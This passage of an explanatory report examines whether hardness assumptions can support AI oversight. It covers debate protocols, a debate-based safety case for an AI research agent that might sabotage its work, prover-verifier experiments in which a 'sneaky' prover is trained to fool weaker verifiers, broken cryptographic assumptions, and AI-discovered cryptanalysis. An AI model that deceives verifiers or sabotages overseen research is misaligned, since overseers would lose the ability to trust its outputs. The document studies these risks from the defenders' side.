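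Getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of rounds. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, there are 100,000 possible endpoints. If ρ = 2, about 32 debates might be enough, ignoring constant factors, but if ρ = 10, debate is no better than checking endpoints at random. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for computer-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

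Stability matters only for usefulness. If Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, the protocol rejects that answer, but Bob can still defeat her false answers on average. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the mistake, and the revised proof appeared in July 2026.

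By the soundness theorem, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a good strategy that needs only somewhat more computation. The bound on his computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so q has to be small. A bigger problem is that nobody can run the procedure that the proof uses to construct Bob's strategy, because each step requires true answers that would take exponential computation to find. As with hash collisions, a good strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it, but here the overseer is the one who needs to find it. Training might still find a good strategy for Bob, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

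### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works in an offline data centre, and developers train it with prover–estimator debate before and during use. The case claims that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy, and that the agent's answers are mostly correct near such an equilibrium. It also claims that the answers stay mostly correct during use and that a small proportion of wrong answers can't cause unacceptable harm.

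Several more specific premises support these claims, and about half of them concern computation.

| Premise | Type of claim | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Models near equilibrium exist, and Bob needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than Alice | Complexity | A mathematical proof |
| Training can find such models in a realistic time | Complexity | Weak evidence from a simpler type of game |
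| Obfuscated arguments don't win | Complexity | A proof about the debate protocol |
| Small errors in probabilities rarely change the conclusion | Complexity, but it depends on the questions | None yet |
| The models don't avoid strategies that training would reward | Behaviour of the models | Early ideas for tests |
| The human judgements, and the model that imitates them, are reliable enough | Psychology and machine learning | Proposed trials and tests |
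| Errors stay rare during use and do limited damage | Engineering | Continued training, isolation and regular resets |

The complexity premises are that certain tasks, such as finding a good strategy for Bob, are feasible for the honest side. None of them requires a problem to be too hard for a dishonest model. The existence of an unbreakable code wouldn't make any of them true, so this argument needs a different kind of evidence from the claim that a watermark is unforgeable.

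Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system after developers have built it, whereas safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### What experiments have measured

Experiments could show whether weak verifiers have an advantage. Irving and colleagues tried a very simple debate in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that could see nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But this judge lacked information, not computing power. According to Buhl and colleagues, later experiments with people and language models found that debate helped when the debaters had information that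 the judge didn't, but by 2025 this had not carried over to cases with little or no difference in information. The theorems about debate mainly concern differences in computing power, so the experiments provide little evidence for them.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested a gap in capability more directly in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, then trained a larger prover to play two roles. They rewarded the prover in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. They repeated this over several rounds, adding the prover's latest solutions to the verifier's training data.

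The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computation as the prover's. At 1/10,000, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, possibly because a prover of the same size can predict its mistakes. To test soundness, the researchers trained new provers solely to deceive the verifiers. From the second round on, verifiers at 1/100 of the prover's size resisted all three types of attack for up to 8,000 training steps. Those at 1/1,000 remained vulnerable to two of the attacks for several rounds.

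People given 45 seconds to check each solution also found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge as training progressed. A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems, a difference the researchers call a legibility tax, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people judged them less accurately.

These results measure one part of soundness, resistance to particular attacks by provers of a particular size. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every prover in the model family. They also assumed the checker's advantage instead of measuring it, by supposing that the verifier can't solve the problems without help. They trained both models on problems whose answers they already knew, but an overseer of a more capable system often won't have such answers.

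More recent work measures how well language models check proofs without this kind of training. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested 24 models on proofs in a simple formal notation, where software could determine whether each proof was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3, while o3 correctly judged 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better. But high average accuracy does not guarantee soundness, because a prover may be able to submit many false proofs. If a checker wrongly accepts 10% of false proofs, and its mistakes are independent, a prover who submits 22 false proofs has a 90% chance of getting at least one accepted.

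Submitting the same proof again might also work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had two smaller models grade each proof up to seven times. The chance that a model gave the same verdict every time fell slowly as the number of gradings increased.

One way to avoid relying on a learned verifier, which may be unreliable, is to write the verifier by hand. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum did this in 2024 with self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier through an interactive proof. Chen and colleagues explain that soundness has its usual meaning here, so it doesn't depend on how the developers trained the model. Training affects only how often the model proves its correct answers, and the guarantee for this is an average over a given distribution of questions. The overseer gets the same protection as in the example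 of 91 and 119, but only for computations that already have an interactive proof. How much the verifier gains depends on how hard the computation would have been for it to do alone.

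## How often people have broken hardness assumptions

The main evidence for the conjectures behind watermarks, undetectable backdoors and succinct arguments is that capable people have tried to refute them and failed. Cryptographers have relied on this kind of evidence for about fifty years, and some of the assumptions they accepted were later broken. A break can hurt or help an overseer, depending on the oversight argument, so the frequency of breaks matters.

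### Seven assumptions that failed

The table lists some well-known failures. "Broken" means someone published an attack far better than the designers had thought possible, even if running it was impractical at the time.

| Assumption | Introduced | Broken | Years survived | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle–Hellman knapsack encryption is secure | 1978 | 1982 | 4 | Polynomial-time decryption without the key |
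| MD5 collisions are infeasible to find | 1992 | 2004 | 12 | Collisions, later within seconds |
| SHA-1 collisions are infeasible to find | 1995 | 2005 in theory, 2017 in practice | 10 or 22 | First collision took about 2⁶³ hash computations |
| Discrete logarithms are hard in small characteristic | Late 1970s | 2013 | About 35 | Quasi-polynomial algorithm |
| Multilinear maps are secure | 2013 | 2015 | 2 | Polynomial-time attacks on key exchange |
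| Rainbow signatures are secure | 2005 | 2022 | 17 | Secret key in a weekend on a laptop |
| SIDH key exchange is secure | 2011 | 2022 | 11 | Secret key in minutes on one processor core |

These examples are famous because people used or built on them, so they aren't a random sample. Still, five of the seven survived at least ten years, so a decade without a published attack is only moderately reassuring.

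Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's knapsack scheme was one of the first public-key systems. Its private key is a list in which each number is larger than the sum of those before it, such as 2, 3, 7, 14. The owner of such a list can easily work out which entries add up to a given total by starting from the largest. To disguise the list, the owner multiplies each entry by 12 and keeps the remainder modulo 31, which gives the public list 24, 5, 22, 13. A sender encrypts the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 by adding the first, third and fourth public numbers to get 59. The owner multiplies 59 by 13 modulo 31, which undoes the multiplication by 12, and gets 23. This is 2 + 7 + 14, the first, third and fourth private numbers, so the owner recovers the bits.

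This subset-sum problem is among the hardest in NP for arbitrary lists, but the scheme's public lists are made from easy ones, so the problem's hardness was weaker evidence for the scheme than it seemed. In 1982, Adi Shamir showed how to efficiently find a multiplier and modulus that turn a public list back into an easy one. Rainbow failed in a similar way. Its public key is a system of quadratic equations that looks random but has hidden layers that let the owner solve it easily. Ward Beullens found a fast way to uncover the layers, but as far as anyone knows, random systems of the same kind are still hard to solve.

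Researchers can now find collisions, or two inputs with the same fingerprint, for the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, but nobody has published a practical way to find an input that matches a given fingerprint for either one. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found MD5 collisions in 2004, and by 2008 researchers had used collisions to create a fake authority that could vouch for any website. Wang and two co-authors described an attack on SHA-1 in 2005, but it required too much computation to be practical. A team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first SHA-1 collision in 2017. Many users still hadn't switched to another function by then, though they had had plenty of time.

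The discrete logarithm problem is to find x given g and gˣ. Modulo 17, for example, 3ˣ = 13 has the solution x = 4. Some designers replaced arithmetic modulo a prime with fields of small characteristic, such as number systems with 2ⁿ elements, where hardware calculates quickly. In 2013 Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Antoine Joux and Emmanuel Thomé found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for these fields, and in 2019 a team computed a logarithm in a field with 2³⁰⁷⁵⁰ elements. The algorithm exploits structure that arithmetic modulo a large prime lacks, so it did not break the most common uses of discrete logarithms.

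Multilinear maps let people add and multiply hidden numbers, up to a fixed number of multiplications, and test whether the result is zero. Theorists used them in the first candidates for program obfuscation. The designers had to publish a value that makes the zero test possible, and attackers found that successful tests leak information about the secrets. By 2015 attackers had broken the key exchange built on each of the two 2013 designs. They also broke a repaired version of one design in less than a year.

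### How SIDH failed

SIDH (supersingular isogeny Diffie–Hellman) let two people agree on a secret key. It used elliptic curves, whose points can be added together, and isogenies, which are maps between these curves that preserve addition. Alice's secret was a chain of small isogenies starting at a public curve, and her public key included the curve where the chain ended. Recovering a chain from only its first and last curves is the general isogeny problem, and nobody has published an efficient algorithm for it, even for quantum computers.

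If Alice published only the last curve, Bob couldn't combine his secret with hers, so she also publishes where her chain sends two known points. The general problem doesn't include this extra information, and no one had proved that the problem stayed hard with it. Christophe Petit found in 2017 that the extra information weakened some unusual versions of SIDH, but his attack didn't work on the versions people wanted to use.

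In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the points to test partial guesses. An attacker guesses the beginning of a chain and uses the published points to build a map from a two-dimensional object made of two elliptic curves. The map leads to another object, which splits into two elliptic curves if the guess is right and almost certainly doesn't if the guess is wrong. The test depends on a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, in a part of geometry that few cryptographers knew.

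The attacker can therefore recover the chain one step at a time. In the smallest version of SIKE, the encryption scheme built on SIDH, one party's chain has 137 steps with about three options each. Trying every chain would take about 3¹³⁷, or 2²¹⁷, attempts, but checking each step separately takes a few hundred tests. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) reports that the first attack took about ten minutes on one processor core, and that a later attack broke a much larger version in 11 seconds. Both attacks rely on the extra points, so isogeny schemes that don't publish such points survived.

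### The survivors

The assumption that factoring is hard has held since 1977, although the attacks have improved greatly. That year *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit number as a challenge, with an estimate that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994 with a better algorithm and about 1,600 computers. By 2020 the record for such challenge numbers was 250 digits, while a 2048-bit RSA key has 617. Users had to lengthen their keys to keep using RSA.

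The assumption that elliptic-curve logarithms are hard to compute has held up better since Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed using them in cryptography in 1985. Researchers found fast attacks on several special families of curves, but the best published attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve still takes about 2¹²⁸ steps without a quantum computer. The cipher AES dates from 1998, and the best published attack on AES-128 is only about four times faster than trying every key (2¹²⁶ steps instead of 2¹²⁸).

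Lattice problems without extra algebraic structure also remain unbroken, but their security estimates keep falling. The cr.yp.to blog cites papers from October and December 2025 that each claim to remove a few more bits of security. It also describes a flaw in an early version of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that uses plain learning with errors. If people send 2⁴⁰ messages to one public key, an attacker can decrypt one of them with a large but feasible computation. This attack doesn't solve learning with errors. The scheme could be easier to break than that problem because the reduction from the problem to the scheme was loose.

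Any list of unbroken assumptions can account only for published attacks. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards, most of which use lattices, but didn't say whether the weaknesses affect factoring or elliptic curves.

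### Counting failures in a fixed group

We can't calculate a failure rate from famous examples, because nobody knows how many other proposals to count. Bernstein instead used a group that someone else had already defined. It consisted of the 69 submissions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted in 2017 for its competition for encryption and signature schemes that resist quantum computers.

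Bernstein counted a submission as broken if, by 1 November 2023, somebody had publicly shown that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128. NIST required submissions to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, and estimated that finding an AES-128 key takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. Bernstein counted unclear cases as unbroken. He considered only the original specifications, so software bugs and later redesigns did not affect the count.

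The first three rows of the table are Bernstein's results. The last two extend the count to NIST's later choices, using attacks published by early December 2026.

| Group of submissions | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 69 posted in 2017 | 33 | 48% |
| The 48 still unbroken at the end of the first round, in January 2019 | 12 | 25% |
| The 28 that NIST selected for the second round | 10 | 36% |
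| The 7 finalists that NIST named in 2020 | 1 (Rainbow) | 14% |
| The 5 that NIST had chosen to standardise by 2025 | 0 | 0% |

Researchers demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 broken submissions. Breaking HK17 took about 2¹⁶ simple computations, and an attack on another scheme recovered its secret key in under a minute. Other failures were much milder. EMBLEM fell about seven bits short of the required security, and nobody could carry out the attack in practice.

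NIST's selection for the second round did worse than chance. A random choice of 28 of the 48 unbroken submissions would have included, on average, seven of the twelve that later failed, but NIST's choice included ten. Bernstein calculated that this would happen less than 1% of the time if failures were independent. He suggested that NIST might have favoured speed over security, or that its choices might have attracted more attacks. But the failures were not independent. The ten came from only six lines of attack, one of which broke four schemes at once and another of which broke two related schemes, so the effective sample is smaller than ten.

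A scheme can also be broken without its hardness conjecture being false. BIG QUAKE and Round2 failed because of how they used hash functions. An attacker who could submit altered ciphertexts and observe the responses could break NTS-KEM, but it used the same kind of error-correcting code as Classic McEliece, which remains unbroken. The failure rate for the underlying problems is therefore lower than 48%. An overseer who relies on a complete scheme should worry about flaws in the scheme as well as false conjectures.

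### Narrower groups and the bias towards survivors

The rate falls in the later rows partly because NIST removed schemes once people had broken them. Any group chosen to exclude broken schemes starts with a failure rate of zero, and finding the remaining attacks takes time. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round only weeks before researchers broke it. The last two groups are also small, and one failure in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 58%.

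Other competitions have had high failure rates too. Bernstein cites an estimate, based on the 15 candidates in the contest that produced AES, that about a third of such proposals are publicly broken within a year. NESSIE, a European evaluation project, recommended the signature scheme SFLASH in 2003, and four years later researchers could forge a signature in about a second.

Deployed standards are hard to count because people disagree about which ones to include. The American government has standardised four main generations of hash functions, SHA-0 to SHA-3, and researchers have found collisions in only the first two. The old cipher DES became insecure mainly because its 56-bit key was too short, not because of a surprising discovery.

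A list of foundational conjectures would look safer than any of these groups, because people usually call a conjecture foundational only after it has survived for a long time. In 1980, someone might reasonably have listed knapsack encryption alongside factoring. A fair rate for foundational conjectures would need a list made at the time, including conjectures since forgotten. Even long survival doesn't guarantee safety, as the 2013 result on discrete logarithms showed. The 3-SAT algorithm that an OpenAI model found in October 2026 also refuted a conjecture more than two decades old, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time.

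### Unequal scrutiny and secret breaks

A scheme can also remain unbroken because nobody competent has looked at it closely. None of the NIST breaks that Bernstein counted used a quantum attack, even though the competition was meant to find schemes that resist quantum computers. He suggests that the rules may have discouraged such attacks. Breaking AES-128 takes about 2¹²⁸ ordinary operations or 2⁶⁴ quantum ones, if all operations are counted equally, and a submission had to resist both kinds of attack. For almost all submissions, the best known attacks were closer to the ordinary limit than to the quantum one, so researchers had more reason to improve ordinary attacks. Lattice researchers pointed out a promising quantum speed-up in a 2021 paper, but nobody published a detailed estimate of the resources it would need until 2023.

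Some people have found attacks and kept them secret. IBM's designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers, in 1974, but it wasn't published until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and published it around 1990. The US National Security Agency had SHA-0 replaced in 1995 because of a flaw it wouldn't describe, and researchers outside the agency published an attack three years later. The Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, used a Microsoft certificate forged with an MD5 collision technique that academic researchers hadn't seen before.

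Published failure rates are therefore lower bounds on what the best-informed attackers, possibly including a supervised AI system, can do.

### False alarms

People also announce breaks that turn out to be wrong. Three recent examples concern quantum algorithms for lattices or for the related dihedral problems. Moore and Young (2022) announced a fast algorithm in *A Quantum Polynomial-Time Solution to The Dihedral Hidden Subgroup Problem* and withdrew it four days later. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors. Within eight days other researchers found an error in its ninth step, and Chen acknowledged it. In *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms*, Zhang (2025) proposed a replacement for that step. Apon (2025) objected that the first version of the replacement required knowing the answer in advance, and that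 a later version was based on a misunderstanding of quantum mechanics.

The third claim came from Daniel Simon, whose earlier work helped inspire Peter Shor's quantum factoring algorithm. In August 2026 he announced a method that would also have broken learning with errors, in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026). The dihedral coset problem is to find a secret n-bit number d. Each sample has a random n-bit label y and a quantum bit whose angle is d × y/2ⁿ of a full turn. For example, if n = 4, d = 5 and y = 6, the angle is 30/16 of a turn, which is the same as 14/16. The solver can't read the angle directly, because measuring one quantum bit reveals very little about it.

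Oded Regev's method combines many samples into a quantum superposition of subsets of the labels. The subsets fall into two groups with different sums, and the last bit of d determines whether the groups have the same or opposite signs. To read this bit, the algorithm has to erase the record of the individual subsets and then make the two groups interfere. Regev's method would need a fast algorithm for subset-sum, the problem behind knapsack encryption, and nobody has one. Simon proposed a way to read the bit without such an algorithm.

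*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) follows the response to the claim day by day. Within a week, several cryptographers had found gaps in two of the supporting proofs. Simon revised one of the proofs on 11 August, and Daniel Apon replied that night with a one-page counterexample. Four days later, a more general result made the remaining repairs irrelevant.

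Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *A Fourier-Label Information-Loss Barrier for Dihedral Coset Algorithms*, proved that the algorithm itself can't work efficiently, so a better analysis wouldn't help. After the subsets have formed, the algorithm uses only the leading bits of sums of short groups of labels, so deleting the lower two thirds of every label would barely change its behaviour. But those lower bits determine exactly which subsets can interfere, and averaging over them destroys the interference.

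Their theorem covers any algorithm that follows this approach and reduces each label to one of K possible values. With m samples, such an algorithm's advantage in telling whether d is odd or even is at most m√(K/2ⁿ). If it keeps a third of each label, K is 2^(n/3) and the bound is m/2^(n/3). Simon's construction needs at least about n¹³ samples, so at n = 1,000 the bound is around 2⁻²⁰⁴. Bernstein (2026) noted that the proof is computer-checked. Simon posted another revision in October, but Gupte and colleagues have not withdrawn their result.

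All three original claims failed within two weeks. An overseer who replaced lattice-based signatures after each announcement would have acted on three wrong results. But announcements that attract many experts are easier to check than obscure claims, so these cases don't show that people find most errors this quickly.

### The low-degree conjecture

Some hardness conjectures are about detecting patterns in random data. One is the planted clique conjecture, which the theorem about backdoors in ReLU networks relies on. Since nobody can prove such conjectures, researchers often test whether simple statistics can find the pattern, such as the number of edges in a graph, which is a polynomial of degree 1 in the data, or the number of triangles, which has degree 3.

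A random graph on 1,000 points, where each pair is joined with probability 1/2, has about 249,750 edges, with a standard deviation of about 353. Joining every pair in a group of 30 points adds only about 218 edges, which is hard to distinguish from this normal variation, but doing the same with a group of 100 adds about 2,475, which is easy to notice. The low-degree advantage is the largest such difference, in standard deviations, that any polynomial up to a given degree can show.

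In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that this measure can predict when a problem is hard. If the advantage stays bounded for polynomials up to a degree slightly above log n, then no polynomial-time test should reliably find the pattern. The conjecture applies only when the pattern doesn't depend on how the points are numbered and the data contain some random noise. The noise requirement excludes methods such as Gaussian elimination, which solves exact linear equations but fails once a few are wrong. In a broader version of the conjecture, a higher degree means a longer running time.

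Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, disproved a version of the conjecture for real numbers. The noise in that version left some numbers unchanged, and one exact real number can carry unlimited information. They suggested a different kind of noise that would block their counterexample, and most researchers continued to use the low-degree method. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, list dozens of problems to which people had applied the method, including planted clique and sparse principal component analysis. People had also used it to support the security of some cryptographic proposals.

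Buhai and colleagues disproved the broader version under its intended conditions. They hid noisy values of a polynomial in a graph so that low-degree statistics cannot distinguish it from a random graph, even at degrees close to n. Under the conjecture, finding the pattern should take nearly exponential time, but a decoding algorithm for error-correcting codes finds it in about n^(log n) steps.

This left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could also defeat the prediction. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) showed that one can, using a construction found with help from ChatGPT. In the planted graph, each point has a hidden location, and an algebraic rule on pairs of locations determines which points are joined. The test takes about √n points and records which of a few reference points each one is joined to. It then multiplies the entries of each record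 in many combinations and checks whether the resulting lists satisfy a linear equation, which they almost certainly don't in a random graph. Noise changes most of the lists in the planted graph but leaves enough unchanged for the test to work. Ignoring constant factors, the test needs about n² steps. For a graph with a million points, that is about 2⁴⁰, compared with 2⁴⁰⁰ for the 2025 method.

Neither counterexample solves planted clique, because both use graphs built for the purpose. Buhai and colleagues still consider a low advantage some evidence that a problem is hard. But researchers had also treated the lack of a counterexample as a reason to believe the general conjecture, and a counterexample appeared after only seven years.

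### What the failures had in common

Many of the failed assumptions were young. People broke 21 of the 69 submissions to NIST in about the first 13 months. The rate then fell sharply, but they still broke 12 of the remaining 48 over the next 57 months, or about 6% a year. An attack can also appear much later, as one did on Rainbow after 17 years.

Algebraic structure is another warning sign. The knapsack lists, Rainbow's equations and the small-characteristic fields all had regularities that attackers could use, and Mao's counterexample works because of a similar weakness. The 1978 McEliece encryption scheme is still secure with its original type of code, but researchers have broken several variants that use more regular codes. Structure is an imperfect guide, however, because public-key encryption needs some of it, elliptic curves have a great deal, and MD5 failed despite having little.

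The attacks that broke SIDH and multilinear maps depended on side information that the schemes published. People had trusted these schemes partly because a more general problem seemed hard, but that problem doesn't give attackers the extra information. The public matrix in some watermarking schemes raises the same concern.

It is harder to measure how few people have studied an assumption, because nobody records the hours spent on failed attacks. Kani's theorem had been available for 14 years when SIDH appeared, and it took another 11 years for anyone to use the theorem to attack SIDH. Planted XOR, which some of the watermarking codes rely on, is also new to most cryptanalysts. Signatures built only from a standard hash function such as SHA-256 rely on a function that many people have been trying to break since 2001.

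## AI systems as cryptanalysts

People found all the breaks that Bernstein counted in the NIST competition. In 2026, AI systems began to find attacks themselves and also proved new results about which problems are hard. The table lists the main findings that AI companies have announced. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

| Month | Target | Finding | How people checked it |
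|---|---|---|---|
| July | HAWK signatures | The cost of breaking the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ | They ran the attack |
| July | AES-128 with 7 rounds instead of 10 | An attack 200 to 800 times faster than before, but still infeasible | Two researchers studied it for nearly a month |
| October | 3-SAT | An algorithm slightly faster than exponential time | Lean proof and outside experts |
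| November | Structured lattices | A quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm | Lean proof of the main claims and outside experts |
| November | VP versus VNP | A proof that the two classes differ | Lean proof and a second checking program |
| December | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### HAWK and shortened ciphers

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round of its current signature competition, and that HAWK was the only one based on lattices. By then it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

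To recover a HAWK key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices. In two dimensions, this is like being given a square grid and a confusing description of a tilted copy, then having to work out the tilt. Knowing a lattice's symmetries can help the attacker. The half-turn is no use, because every two-dimensional lattice looks the same after one, but a square grid also looks the same after a quarter-turn. Earlier work, including a paper by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had shown that an attacker who could efficiently find an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice could break the scheme faster, but nobody knew whether an attacker could do so.

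Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a cryptographic weakness. Several copies of the model worked on the problem for about 60 hours, which cost roughly $100,000. They read the literature, ran computer experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. Their human supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the work.

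The attack reduces the computation needed to break the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million. That version exists only as a challenge for cryptanalysts, and the attack is still impractical at the sizes intended for real use. Designers could restore the original security level by doubling the key size, but this would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK over its competitors.

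The second July result concerns AES, which scrambles each block of data by repeating a set of operations called a round. With a 128-bit key, AES uses ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. The best earlier attacks of this type on seven rounds stored a huge table of possible intermediate values, then worked from the other end of the cipher and looked for matches. At one stage, the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look up each one separately.

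Mythos found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 guesses, so a single lookup covers them. In a simpler example, adding an unknown number to every entry of the list 5, 9, 12 changes the entries but leaves the differences between neighbours at 4 and 3, so one can look up the differences in a table without guessing the number. The AES fingerprint takes longer to compute than the values it replaces, but with further improvements the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time.

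This saves about eight to ten bits of work, but the attack is still far from practical. It takes about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Encrypting them at a billion messages a second would take about 1.3 quadrillion years.

Some of Anthropic's less developed results are larger advances on weaker targets. The best published attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ units of work. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on six rounds of the cipher Serpent. Full LEA has 24 rounds and full Serpent has 32, so these attacks endanger neither. Gains against the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 were less than tenfold.

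Anthropic worked with researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing language models. Tests on a fixed set of targets are useful because they record failures as well as successes, whereas company announcements mostly describe what worked.

### What a faster 3-SAT algorithm means for one-way functions

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each involving at most three true-or-false variables, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Solving it means finding values that satisfy every condition. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this takes at least 2^(εn) steps for n variables, for some fixed ε above zero. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that models at OpenAI and Anthropic both found refutations on 16 October. OpenAI published ten days later,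 and Anthropic announced its result within hours.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of both algorithms as 2 to the power n log log n/√log n, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant were 1, the exponent would be about 0.97n for a million variables and 0.32n for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables. The ratio of the exponent to n falls extremely slowly, but it eventually drops below every positive ε, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

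Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before the Anthropic algorithm overtakes the best older ones. Even after improvements that Majdoddin found with Claude's help, the problem must have about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and that is in the favourable case where there are as many conditions as variables. In general, it must have about 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's can help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better constants alone won't make the method practical.

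The refutation still bears on one-way functions, because an algorithm that solves every 3-SAT problem can also be used to invert functions. Suppose an attacker has y and wants an x with f(x) = y. The attacker writes the computation of f as a series of simple logical steps and introduces a variable for each. For example, the step "z is true exactly when u and v are both true" becomes three conditions:

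- z is false or u is true
- z is false or v is true
- z is true, or u is false, or v is false

Adding conditions that fix the output to y gives a 3-SAT problem whose solutions reveal a suitable x.

The number of variables is now roughly the number of steps in the computation, which is usually much larger than the length of x. If x has n bits and computing f takes 10n steps, the new algorithm beats trying all 2ⁿ inputs for large enough n. If computing f takes n log n steps, the exponent becomes about n√log n × log log n, which is larger than n, so the attacker does better by trying every input. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports the same obstacle for several graph problems, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) also emphasises that the speed-up carries over through translations of linear size. Multiplication by the school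 method takes about n² steps, so translating factoring into 3-SAT this way gives no speed-up.

The refutation therefore rules out one kind of one-way function, which can be computed in a number of steps proportional to n but takes exponential time to invert. Some proposed one-way functions can be computed that quickly because each output bit depends on only a few input bits. They could still be one-way in the ordinary sense, which requires resistance only to polynomial-time attackers.

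One-way functions could even be subexponentially secure, which *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (2026) defines as resisting attackers who run for 2^(n^ε) steps, for some fixed ε above zero. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't contradict this, because it takes more than 2^(n^0.99) steps once n is large enough. RSA has remained in use for decades despite subexponential factoring algorithms.

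Complexity theorists can also rely on a weaker conjecture. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed what is now called the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under this older conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents. But an algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute it too, and the October algorithms' failure to refute it is only modest evidence that nobody will find one that does.

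Experts had disagreed about the Exponential Time Hypothesis before October. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT recalls being a prominent sceptic and says he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the result. A conjecture's failure should reduce confidence in other conjectures less if leading researchers had openly doubted it than if nearly everyone had believed it.

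### Structured lattices

In the lattice result that Anthropic published on 30 November, an unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards for key agreement and signatures, which are already in use. These standards use module lattices, which consist of k linked blocks of n coordinates each, with extra algebraic symmetry within each block. The new algorithm exploits this symmetry, which Ryan notes is essentially ignored by the most practical attacks on lattice schemes.

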